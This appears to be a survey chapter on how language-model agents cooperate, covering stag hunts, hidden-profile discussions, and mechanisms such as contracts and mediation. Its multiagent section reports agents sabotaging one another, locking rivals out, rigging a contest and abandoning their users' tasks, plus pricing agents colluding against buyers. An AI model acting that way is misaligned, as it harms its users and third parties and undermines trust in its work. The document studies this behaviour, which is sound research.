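Agents might not need messages if they can see what the others have done. Ilami and Heydari tested this in their ten-agent hunt, where the agents could not send messages. By default, each agent learned only whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many agents had hunted hare. The experimenters then added links that each let one agent see another's past moves, up to the 90 needed for every agent to see every other agent's moves.

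Neither the extra links nor their arrangement had a clear effect on earnings in the stag hunt. The agents mostly hunted stag anyway, which left limited room for improvement. They also already knew how many agents had hunted hare, and it hardly matters which ones did when the hunt needs all ten agents.

In a public goods game, the group scored lower when agents could see more of one another. Its score, which gave later rounds less weight, fell from 9,299 with no links between agents to 5,514 with all 90 links. The payoffs imply that agents contributed about 66 per cent of their tokens with no links and about 29 per cent with every link. Ilami and Heydari conclude that the agents copied one another's low contributions. They tested only one small model, so other models may respond differently.

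Past moves also carry different information from a message about the next one. In a group that has been hunting hare for twenty rounds, every additional link would show an agent one more companion that hunts hare, which is a reason to keep hunting hare. An agent can use a message to announce a move that nobody has made before.

### A truce among three agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides the clearest example of agents escaping a bad state by their own actions. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. The instructions were incompatible, and at first no agent knew that the others existed. There were 120 four-hour episodes per model.

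With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way, and they began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. This resembles a bad equilibrium because an agent that stopped alone would have left the software to its rivals, but none could finish its task while all three kept fighting.

In many episodes, agents ended the conflict by leaving written explanations in the shared project. They recognised that the others were not hostile but following conflicting instructions, apologised, removed what they had planted and asked a person to step in. Anthropic counted an episode as a truce only if all the agents agreed to the resolution. An episode could also end by force, when one agent locked the others out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up, and some conflicts never ended.

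The outcome depended heavily on the model:

- **Claude Mythos 5** reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** had the next-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.
- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview** mostly settled their conflicts within two hours, though not always by truce.
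- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6** mostly ended their conflicts by force or never settled them.

All the models worked in the same set-up, and the two older ones still did badly, so the opportunity to leave messages was not enough. Anthropic suspects that those two failed to consider the other agents' goals. The problem was partly a mistaken belief about motives, which an agent could correct by explaining its instructions. Unlike a simple promise to stop, the explanation also revealed a conflict that a person could resolve.

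The 98 per cent figure probably overstates what talk achieved. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then undid its win and agreed to a truce. An agent that has already won takes less risk by making peace than one that is still under attack. The experiment also did not test agents that were unable to leave messages, so it does not show how many conflicts would have ended without messages.

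A truce between the agents could also leave their users worse off. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest software. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The other two accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

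Two other experiments in the same report had less welcome results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. Compared with mutual cooperation under the usual payoffs, a lone defector gains 2 points in that round, but two players that defect together lose 2 each. Similar agents looking for the best moment to defect are likely to pick the same one. Anthropic does not say whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they did, the textbook argument for defecting in the last round could explain the result.

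In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

Talk lets sellers agree on a price floor. Nothing forced the agents to keep to theirs, but repeated rounds can give them a reason to. Suppose buyers always choose the cheapest seller, and *n* sellers share a total profit of π per round at the agreed price. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost all of π once and nothing afterwards, because the others then sell at cost for good. If the probability of another round is δ, keeping to the floor is worth π/(*n*(1 − δ)) to each seller. The floor can therefore last if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for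 three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

Talking helped the sellers avoid a price war, which is the bad equilibrium for them, but their buyers paid more as a result. Closing the communication channel may not be enough to protect buyers, because agents without one still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices don't prove collusion by themselves, since competition also pushes sellers towards a single price. How far that price stayed above the wholesale cost would be better evidence.

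### Which messages help

A message helps mainly when it addresses what is keeping the group stuck. In the stag hunt, agents are stuck because they are unsure what the others will do next, and in the rewriting conflict they were stuck partly because of a misunderstanding. Talk can resolve both problems, but it cannot remove the gain from defecting in a one-shot dilemma. That requires an enforceable agreement or some other change to the rules.

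Listeners also need to know exactly what the speaker will do. Saying "stag" is specific enough in a game with two actions. In the Phase-Transition game, where agents chose how much to pay, commitments to an exact amount worked but slogans did not.

A message is useful only if everyone whose choice matters reads it in time. In the ten-agent hunt, joining is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others join is above 60 per cent. If eight of them have read the message and are each 99 per cent likely to join, but the ninth has missed it and is only 50 per cent likely to, the chance that all nine join is 46 per cent, which is too low for joining to be worthwhile.

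Agents in more realistic tasks do miss messages. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users separate agents that had to share resources, such as the money for a group food order. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

Truthfulness should matter more in larger groups. In the two-player hunt, talk works even when almost half of the hare hunters lie. In the ten-agent hunt, an agent must be about 94.5 per cent sure that each companion will hunt stag. If half of the agents plan to hunt stag and the agents choose independently, talk works only if fewer than about 6 per cent of the hare hunters lie. The payoffs in that game give hare hunters no reason to lie, but a faulty or hostile agent might do so anyway. None of these experiments varied lying on its own, so it is not known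 how much lying a group of language-model agents can tolerate.

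## Do agents decide better when they reason together?

Agents can talk about what each of them will do, and they can also try to work out together what they ought to do. Reasoning together can mean pooling what members know to find the right answer. It can also mean what philosophers and economists call team reasoning, in which each member works out the best plan for the group and then does its part, with or without any talk. Groups of language-model agents are often poor at pooling facts that only one member knows, though simple rules for the discussion help a lot. On questions that each agent can try to solve alone, discussion tends to make groups more accurate. It also makes them more certain, whether or not they are right.

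### Team reasoning in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a player choosing a best reply must predict the other's choice, which depends in turn on the other's prediction of the first player's choice. This reasoning is circular, so it can't rule out either equilibrium. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain how team reasoning avoids this problem. Each player asks "What do we want?" and then what it should do to play its part. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, and no other combination pays either player as much, so a team reasoner hunts stag.

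Caring about the other player is not enough for this result. Suppose each hunter values the average of the two payoffs. If the other hunts hare, hunting stag is then worth 1.5 and hunting hare is worth 2, so both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. A hunter now needs only a one-sixth probability that the other will hunt stag, instead of two thirds, but it still needs some reason to expect that. A team reasoner compares plans for the pair and chooses the one in which both hunt stag because it is better for the pair.

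Team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair earns 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. However, the economist Michael Bacharach, who developed the theory separately from Robert Sugden, thought the temptation to defect makes people less likely to see themselves as a team.

The main objection to team reasoning is that a player who does its part loses out if the other does not reason the same way. Gold's *Team Reasoning* describes how the theory's two founders, Sugden and Bacharach, dealt with this. For Sugden, a team reasoner acts on the group's plan only if it has some assurance, for instance from a public commitment or experience, that the others will too. For Bacharach, someone who identifies with a group does what is best for it even if some members do not, but allows for their possible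 failure when choosing the plan.

The trust Bacharach's version requires depends on the game. Suppose each of two hunters is a team reasoner with probability *w* and otherwise hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the pair can expect a total of 8*w*² + 6*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)². This exceeds the 4 they would get if both hunted hare when *w* is above 1/3, so a team reasoner needs half as much trust as a self-interested player. The threshold is lower because a hunter who goes after the stag alone leaves more hares for the other.

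In Ilami and Heydari's ten-agent stag hunt, a failed hunt for stag helps nobody, so a team reasoner must be just as sure that the others will join as a self-interested agent must be. A long record of hare hunting would undermine that confidence. Team reasoning therefore seems better suited to avoiding a bad equilibrium than to escaping one, unless the agents can first assure each other that they will switch to stag.

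### When the shared facts mislead

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that all group members share point to the wrong option, while facts that only one member has point to the right one. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 to study groups of people.

Suppose four agents must choose between offices A and B. All four know that A is cheaper, larger and closer to the station. B is quieter, warmer, safer and available sooner, but each agent knows only one of these advantages, and each knows a different one. If all seven advantages matter equally, B is better by 4 to 3. Before the discussion, though, each agent knows three advantages of A and only one of B. The table shows how the comparison changes as agents mention what they know about B.

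| Agents that have mentioned their fact | A against B, for an agent that has spoken | A against B, for an agent that has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | – |

The first agent to speak changes nobody's mind, and if the group decides by majority, a single agent that switches its vote to B doesn't change the decision. Agreement on A is therefore much like a bad equilibrium, although all four agents want the same thing. They all favour B only after all four have spoken. If each agent speaks with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others, all four speak only 41 per cent of the time.

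In less tidy tasks, an agent may not realise that its fact matters. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four agents choose where to evacuate. The shared facts make West City and East Town look better than North Hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they mean it will probably flood. The other two agents hold facts about a truck and a fire that together rule out the tunnel to East Town.

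### How well groups pool their facts

The evacuation task is one of 65 in HiddenBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from hidden profiles. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts but rarely with one agent's share. Across 15 models, agents averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, against 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 per cent, while discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy.

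People also struggle with these tasks. On three of them, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 reached 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts, but groups of GPT-4.1 agents reached only 23.3 per cent after discussion.

The gap has persisted in newer models. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 43 per cent of HiddenBench tasks when the agents spoke in a fixed order, compared with 95 per cent for agents that had all the facts. Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents discuss and choose between two options, such as job candidates or investments, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent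 of the time, which is worse than guessing, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100 per cent.

Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Mythos 5 agents solved most of these tasks without special rules, but no other model Anthropic tested did.

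Larger groups tended to do worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51 per cent of the time in groups of three and 2 per cent in groups of seven. The tasks differed between the two group sizes, and the groups of seven had only five tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But one would expect a drop if the right answer depends on every member speaking up.

### Facts withheld and facts ignored

Anthropic points to two faults that also occur among people. Some members never share information that only they have, and others mention it but do not press it once a consensus has formed. Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of their tasks to look for the source of the problem.

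| Kind of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

Forcing every agent to reveal its facts nearly eliminated the errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents could use the facts but failed to bring them up. However, this test also revealed the facts before any consensus could form, so it removed both faults at once. The summaries distinguish the two faults better because they only repeated what agents had already disclosed. They helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal, which suggests that its groups had often disclosed the decisive facts but not used them. GPT-4.1 gained much less, so its agents probably withheld more facts.

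In the last kind of discussion, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and voted. The office example suggests why this works so well. Each agent's only argument against A is a fact that no other agent knows, so asking for doubts about A brings out the information the group is missing. In ordinary decisions, the facts that members hold back may just as well support the leading option, and asking for doubts would then be less useful.

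Instructions alone achieved less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 37 per cent accuracy when the prompt mentioned that agents had different information, and 47 per cent when it told them to share everything. Asking agents to think step by step made no difference. Making one of the four agents a dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent. A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too soon but can also disrupt a discussion that was going well.

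Babu and colleagues let a program manage the discussion. After every message, each agent estimates how likely each answer is. The program checks how much the agents disagree, whether the last message contained anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then prompts an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a fact that nobody has mentioned. When the program chose among these prompts using simple fixed rules, accuracy averaged 83 per cent across 12 models, compared with about 27 per cent when agents took turns. Accuracy fell most when the program could no longer draw out the agent that had spoken least, while removing challenges had only a modest effect.

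The improvement is large, but the comparison is uneven. The managed groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45 and the other groups' are multiples of 1/195, so they evidently come from different numbers of tasks or runs. The program also tried several possible next messages before choosing one, which required extra computation.

Making agents more willing to accept unusual facts also carries a risk, because a lone member with a surprising report may be lying. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting would help them accept unusual facts but also make them easier to deceive. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which suggests that an agent can accept a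 surprising report from a lone member and still detect lies.

### Ten agents and one number

Agents sometimes need to do different things even when they all have the same information. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked ten agents to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents could not talk or see one another's choices, and they did not know how many agents were in the group.

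If all ten agents choose the same number, their sum is always a multiple of ten. Suppose the hidden number is 83. If everyone chooses 8, the sum of 80 is too low, so everyone moves up to 9. The sum of 90 is too high, so everyone moves back to 8. They can break the cycle if three agents choose 9 while seven stay at 8. Human groups reliably solve the task by developing different roles like these.

Team reasoning does not help much here because many combinations add up to 83 and no single one is best. An agent has no basis for deciding whether it should be one of the three or one of the seven. The most obvious focal point, an equal share each, is impossible in whole numbers.

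Riedl compared three prompts. The first, a plain prompt, recommended always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, which pushed the agents towards the same choice. The second gave each agent a persona with its own background and personality. The third kept the personas and told the agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to complement them. The table shows how many of the 100 groups for each model and prompt found the number.

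| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The clearest gains came from personas alone, in Gemini and Qwen3. Most Llama 3.1 8B groups kept alternating between guesses that were too high and too low. Thinking about the others added little or nothing to the success rate, and it could backfire. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck because they couldn't see how 8 could be too low and 9 too high when the answer had to be a whole number. They overlooked that the others' choices were changing too. Riedl got them to finish more reliably by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

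In the main experiment, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents per prompt, success rates did not differ significantly between prompts, but the agents' behavior did. Personas gave agents steadier individual habits, and the instruction to think about others made their choices fit together better. Groups were more successful when their agents both pursued a common aim and contributed different things, but neither predicted success by itself. Any lasting difference that kept the agents from all moving together seems to have helped, and it did not matter which personas a group contained.

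### More accurate and more certain

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied discussions of questions that each agent could try to answer alone, unlike hidden profiles, where no agent can find the answer without the others. They ran more than 10,000 groups, most made up of 32 copies of one of four small models. Over eight rounds, the agents discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona and received messages from some of the others, and the prompt described each sender as a friendly or unfriendly contact.

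The researchers sampled each agent's answer five times per round. An agent that gave the same answer every time had an opinion of 1 or −1, and one that split three to two had an opinion of 0.2 or −0.2. The group's conviction is the average of the squares of these opinions, so a unanimous agent contributes 1 and one that split three to two contributes 0.04. Conviction rose in every setting. On the maths problems, accuracy rose too, and for all four models more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse.

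El and colleagues explain this with a formula, much like De Marzo and colleagues' conformity equation, for how strongly each contact pulls an agent towards that contact's answer. For GPT-4o mini, a friendly contact had a pull of 3.22 if its answer was right and 2.91 if it was wrong. An agent with only friendly contacts and no leaning of its own is therefore pulled more strongly towards the right answer once more than about 47.5 per cent of those contacts hold it. For the other three models, the threshold was between 46 and 47.5 per cent.

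This head start is small, so if nearly all of an agent's contacts hold the wrong answer, their combined influence easily outweighs that of the few who are right. A wrong consensus can therefore sustain itself, as disfavoured opinions did in De Marzo and colleagues' groups. If the agents' answers were random enough, groups would instead hover around an even split, but the fitted formula placed all four models below that level of randomness.

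The extra pull of correct contacts does not prove that agents recognise better arguments, because agents that each leaned slightly towards the right answer on their own could produce much the same figures. In the formula, a pull of 3.22 from correct contacts and 2.91 from incorrect ones is the same as an equal pull of 3.065 from both, plus 0.155 towards the right answer for every contact. The formula also ignores the content of the messages, and El and colleagues acknowledge this as its main limitation.

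The study is better evidence that groups can avoid a wrong consensus than that they can escape one. Most groups began with weak opinions, so a small advantage for the right answer could decide which consensus formed. No group started in a firm wrong consensus, so the study did not test whether a group would leave one. Repeated runs from the same starting point, with the same personas, contacts and question, often ended differently, so a group may reach a wrong consensus partly by bad luck.

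A group can also become stable without agreeing. In *Stream of Belief*, Yao, Dong and Du (2026) had four copies of Qwen3-8B exchange their internal numerical states instead of text. In one example, each agent saw only some of the links in a network and had to say whether two points were connected. The group settled with three agents answering yes and one no, and further exchanges changed nothing. A majority vote would overrule the fourth agent, even if it held the decisive evidence.

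The political statements had no right answer, but the groups' conviction still rose. With three of the four models, opinions drifted toward the political right over the rounds. An operator therefore cannot tell from a group's growing agreement and confidence alone whether the agents have found a good answer or strengthened a bias they already shared.

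## Which changes to the rules make cooperation hold?

Changing the rules of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can remove the incentive to defect, which careful reasoning and honest talk cannot do. A cooperation mechanism is a rule change that makes cooperation worthwhile even for players who only want points for themselves. In the broadest comparison so far, language-model agents achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when they could sign binding contracts, but less than a third when they could only look up each other's records. However, somebody has to set up and enforce such rules, which can also help agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

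### Four mechanisms in one game

With the usual payoffs, a player earns 5 by defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 by cooperating with a defector.

Repetition penalizes defection if players cooperate only until the other player defects. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a match lasts five rounds on average, and a player can expect 15 points from cooperating throughout but only 9 from defecting from the start.

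Under reputation, players keep changing partners but can see each new partner's past moves. The totals are the same if every future partner checks the record and defects against past defectors. If only a share *r* of them do, a permanent defector can expect 5 − 4*r* in each later round, or 25 − 16*r* over the whole game. This is less than the 15 from cooperating throughout only if more than 62.5 per cent of partners check the record and act on it.

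Mediation lets each player delegate its decision to a third party, the mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance. This mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The table shows what the player on the left earns.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
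| **Defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than the alternatives, and it earns more than defecting if the other player delegates too.

Under contracting, the players agree beforehand that a defector pays a cooperator 3. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector yields 3 instead of 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
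| **Cooperates** | 3 | 3 |
| **Defects** | 2 | 1 |

Once the contract is in force, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 2 would be enough. With a payment of 1.5, a player who defected on a cooperator would still earn 3.5, more than by cooperating.

The mechanisms also differ in what an agent risks when it tries to leave mutual defection on its own. Under repetition or reputation, it earns 0 instead of 1 each time it cooperates with a defector. An agent that delegates to a mediator or accepts a contract loses nothing if the other player doesn't do the same. In theory, mediation and contracting should therefore be better ways out of an established bad equilibrium.

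### A guarantee that a good equilibrium exists

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that if every player strictly prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, then under each of the four mechanisms the players can get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies are best replies to one another from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

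For reputation, the stricter result, a subgame perfect equilibrium, requires detailed records. An agent that defects to punish a cheat gets a defection on its own record, and later partners may mistake it for a cheat. The proof avoids this with a rule that labels every agent good or bad. A good agent becomes bad only if it fails to cooperate with a good partner. To apply the rule, an agent must know whom its partner met before, whom those partners had met, and so on. If records show only the partner's own past rounds, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium.

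As with the folk theorem for repeated games, the existence of a good equilibrium does not mean that agents will play it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that, under these mechanisms, it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for every agent to always defect and reject any contract. To cooperate, each agent must recognise a suitable strategy and expect the others to use it.

### Six models under the same rules

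To see what agents do in practice, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play one another in every combination, producing more than 50,000 decisions. The six were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and records covered the previous three rounds.

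The prisoner's dilemma was one of four games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds. The fourth was a three-player public goods game. The table rescales average earnings so that agents score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

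| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, detailed records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
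| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned at length. In Li and Shirado's experiment, several models without built-in reasoning contributed freely, probably in part because the prompt set no goal, whereas the prompt here told models to maximise points.

Contracting had the highest average, but the ranking varied by game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and its average was within the margin of error of mediation's. Contracting's clearest lead was in the public goods game. With three players, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can penalise only the free-rider. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates also cooperates less often as the group grows. If each agent delegates 80 per cent of the time,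 all of them delegate in 64 per cent of two-player games but only 51 per cent of three-player games.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which two stag hunters earned 5 each. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracting, 4.71 with mediation and 4.79 with repetition. The two reputation versions, which had done worst in the social dilemmas, did best here, at 4.89 and 4.96. Players in a stag hunt need assurance rather than deterrence, and a record of past stag hunting assures a new partner. Contracting adds decisions that the game hardly needs, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in particular still struggled with it.

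Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily agents can see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, predict its partner's behaviour from it and decide how to respond. He cautions that the experiment compared only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions could change the ranking.

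### Proposing and voting

The agents, not the researchers, wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans. Before each game, every agent proposed one and then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The agents then decided whether to accept the winning contract, or whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

Without the vote, agents could easily have failed to agree on a contract. If two agents each sign one of two equally good contracts at random, they sign the same one only half the time. Tewolde and colleagues added the vote to avoid this problem, so their results do not show whether agents could settle on a contract without a procedure for choosing one.

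A group needs only one good proposal, and it usually had one. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agents did, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In most games, all the agents approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Under mediation, delegation was a bigger problem than the proposals, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

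A contract can also leave one agent worse off. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The averages varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

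### When partners change

Repetition and reputation both rely on agents remembering and responding to past behaviour, but agents cooperated far less under reputation, where they met a new partner each round. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the Gemini models defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, before anyone had a record. Agents then defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round. They were less likely to cooperate even with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

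Punishment makes records hard to interpret, as expected from the proof. Suppose a sixth of the population always defects and the other agents, who are honest, defect only against them. An honest agent's last three rounds will then include at least one defection 42 per cent of the time. Agents cooperated less when they had detailed records, even though such records should solve this problem. When there was a reputation system, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in their written reasoning 58 per cent of the time.

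When agents saw only their partner's own record, raising the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered their score in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.54 to 0.32. This was also the opposite of what the theory predicts, since a longer future should make a good record more valuable. The agents evidently were not weighing future rewards as the theory assumes.

Other forms of reputation may work better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a donation game in which a donor gives up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit in return only through its reputation with other agents. Agents share what they know through public gossip. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation if agents read one another's messages before they decide. A sentence saying that an agent refused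 to help someone who deserved it may be easier for agents to use than a table of past moves.

### When the best-paid models spread

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how strategies that earn more spread through a population. Tewolde and colleagues used a version that multiplies each language model's share of the population by exp(0.1 × its average earnings) at every step, then rescales the shares to add up to one. They started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps.

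In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where half the population always cooperates and the other half always defects, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3, so after one step the cooperators' share falls to 46 per cent. It keeps falling until almost everyone defects, and average earnings drop from 2.25 to 1.

Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.8, and the cooperators are replaced by players that cooperate until the other player defects. Two of these conditional cooperators earn 3 each per round. When one meets a defector, it averages 0.8 per round and the defector averages 1.8. In an evenly mixed population, conditional cooperators average 1.9 and defectors 1.4, so cooperation spreads.

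The experiment followed the same pattern. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, which occasionally cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The average rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracting. The researchers did not calculate it for reputation, because reputation scores do not come from separate match-ups between models. Selection had the opposite effect in the single group of six in the collective-risk game, where the agents that contributed less earned the most.

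The outcome still depends on the starting mix of agents. In the repeated game above, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than a seventh of the population. Below that share, selection drives them out. The scores near 1 therefore show that a mixed population can move towards cooperation, but a population in which almost every agent defects might not.

### Agents that know they are similar

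Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, which may give them another reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) turned this into a mechanism by telling each agent how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

They also adapted the definition of an equilibrium by supposing that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its old one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that leaves mutual cooperation expects *b* + 5(1 − *b*), or 5 − 4*b*. This is less than the 3 it gets by staying if *b* is above 1/2, so cooperation then holds. A player that leaves mutual defection expects 3*b*, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying if *b* is above 1/3, so defection then does not hold. If *b* is 0, the definition is the same as Nash's, and if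 *b* is 1, the players must choose whatever is best for them jointly. This reasoning is open to the same objection as the case for cooperating with a replica, which is that one player's choice does not cause the other's.

Six of the nine models tested defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, with most of the change occurring by 60 to 80 per cent. In their written reasoning, they mostly discussed their own points, and they expected a similar partner to choose as they did. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at scores near 100.

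The agents were less careful about where the score came from. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the score as meaningless when the prompt said it measured agreement on random coin tosses or dice rolls. Even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An operator or hostile agent could therefore induce cooperation with a number unrelated to how the partner will act.

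When the similarity scores came from actual tests, the result depended on which test was used. Agents achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gains in the prisoner's dilemma when the scores measured agreement on moral questions or personality tests, close to the result for mediation in *CoopEval*. They achieved only about 2 per cent when the scores measured agreement on very hard exam questions, because that agreement was so low. When the models judged each other's similarity from written explanations of those exam answers, they achieved 57 per cent, because they rated one another as far more alike than their answers were.

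### Changing what agents learn to want

An operator that trains all the agents in a group can change their rewards directly. In Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, three small models work on a problem in turn, and each sees at least the previous answer. Their method, MAC-SPGG, starts from a public goods game and gives agent *i* the reward

*R*ᵢ = −cost + (ρ/*n*)*C* − *P*[*C* < *B*] + γ(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C*,

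where *n* is the number of agents, *c*ᵢ the quality of the agent's own answer and *C* that of the final answer. The agent pays a penalty *P* if the final answer misses a threshold *B*. The last term is a bonus that grows with both its own score and the group's.

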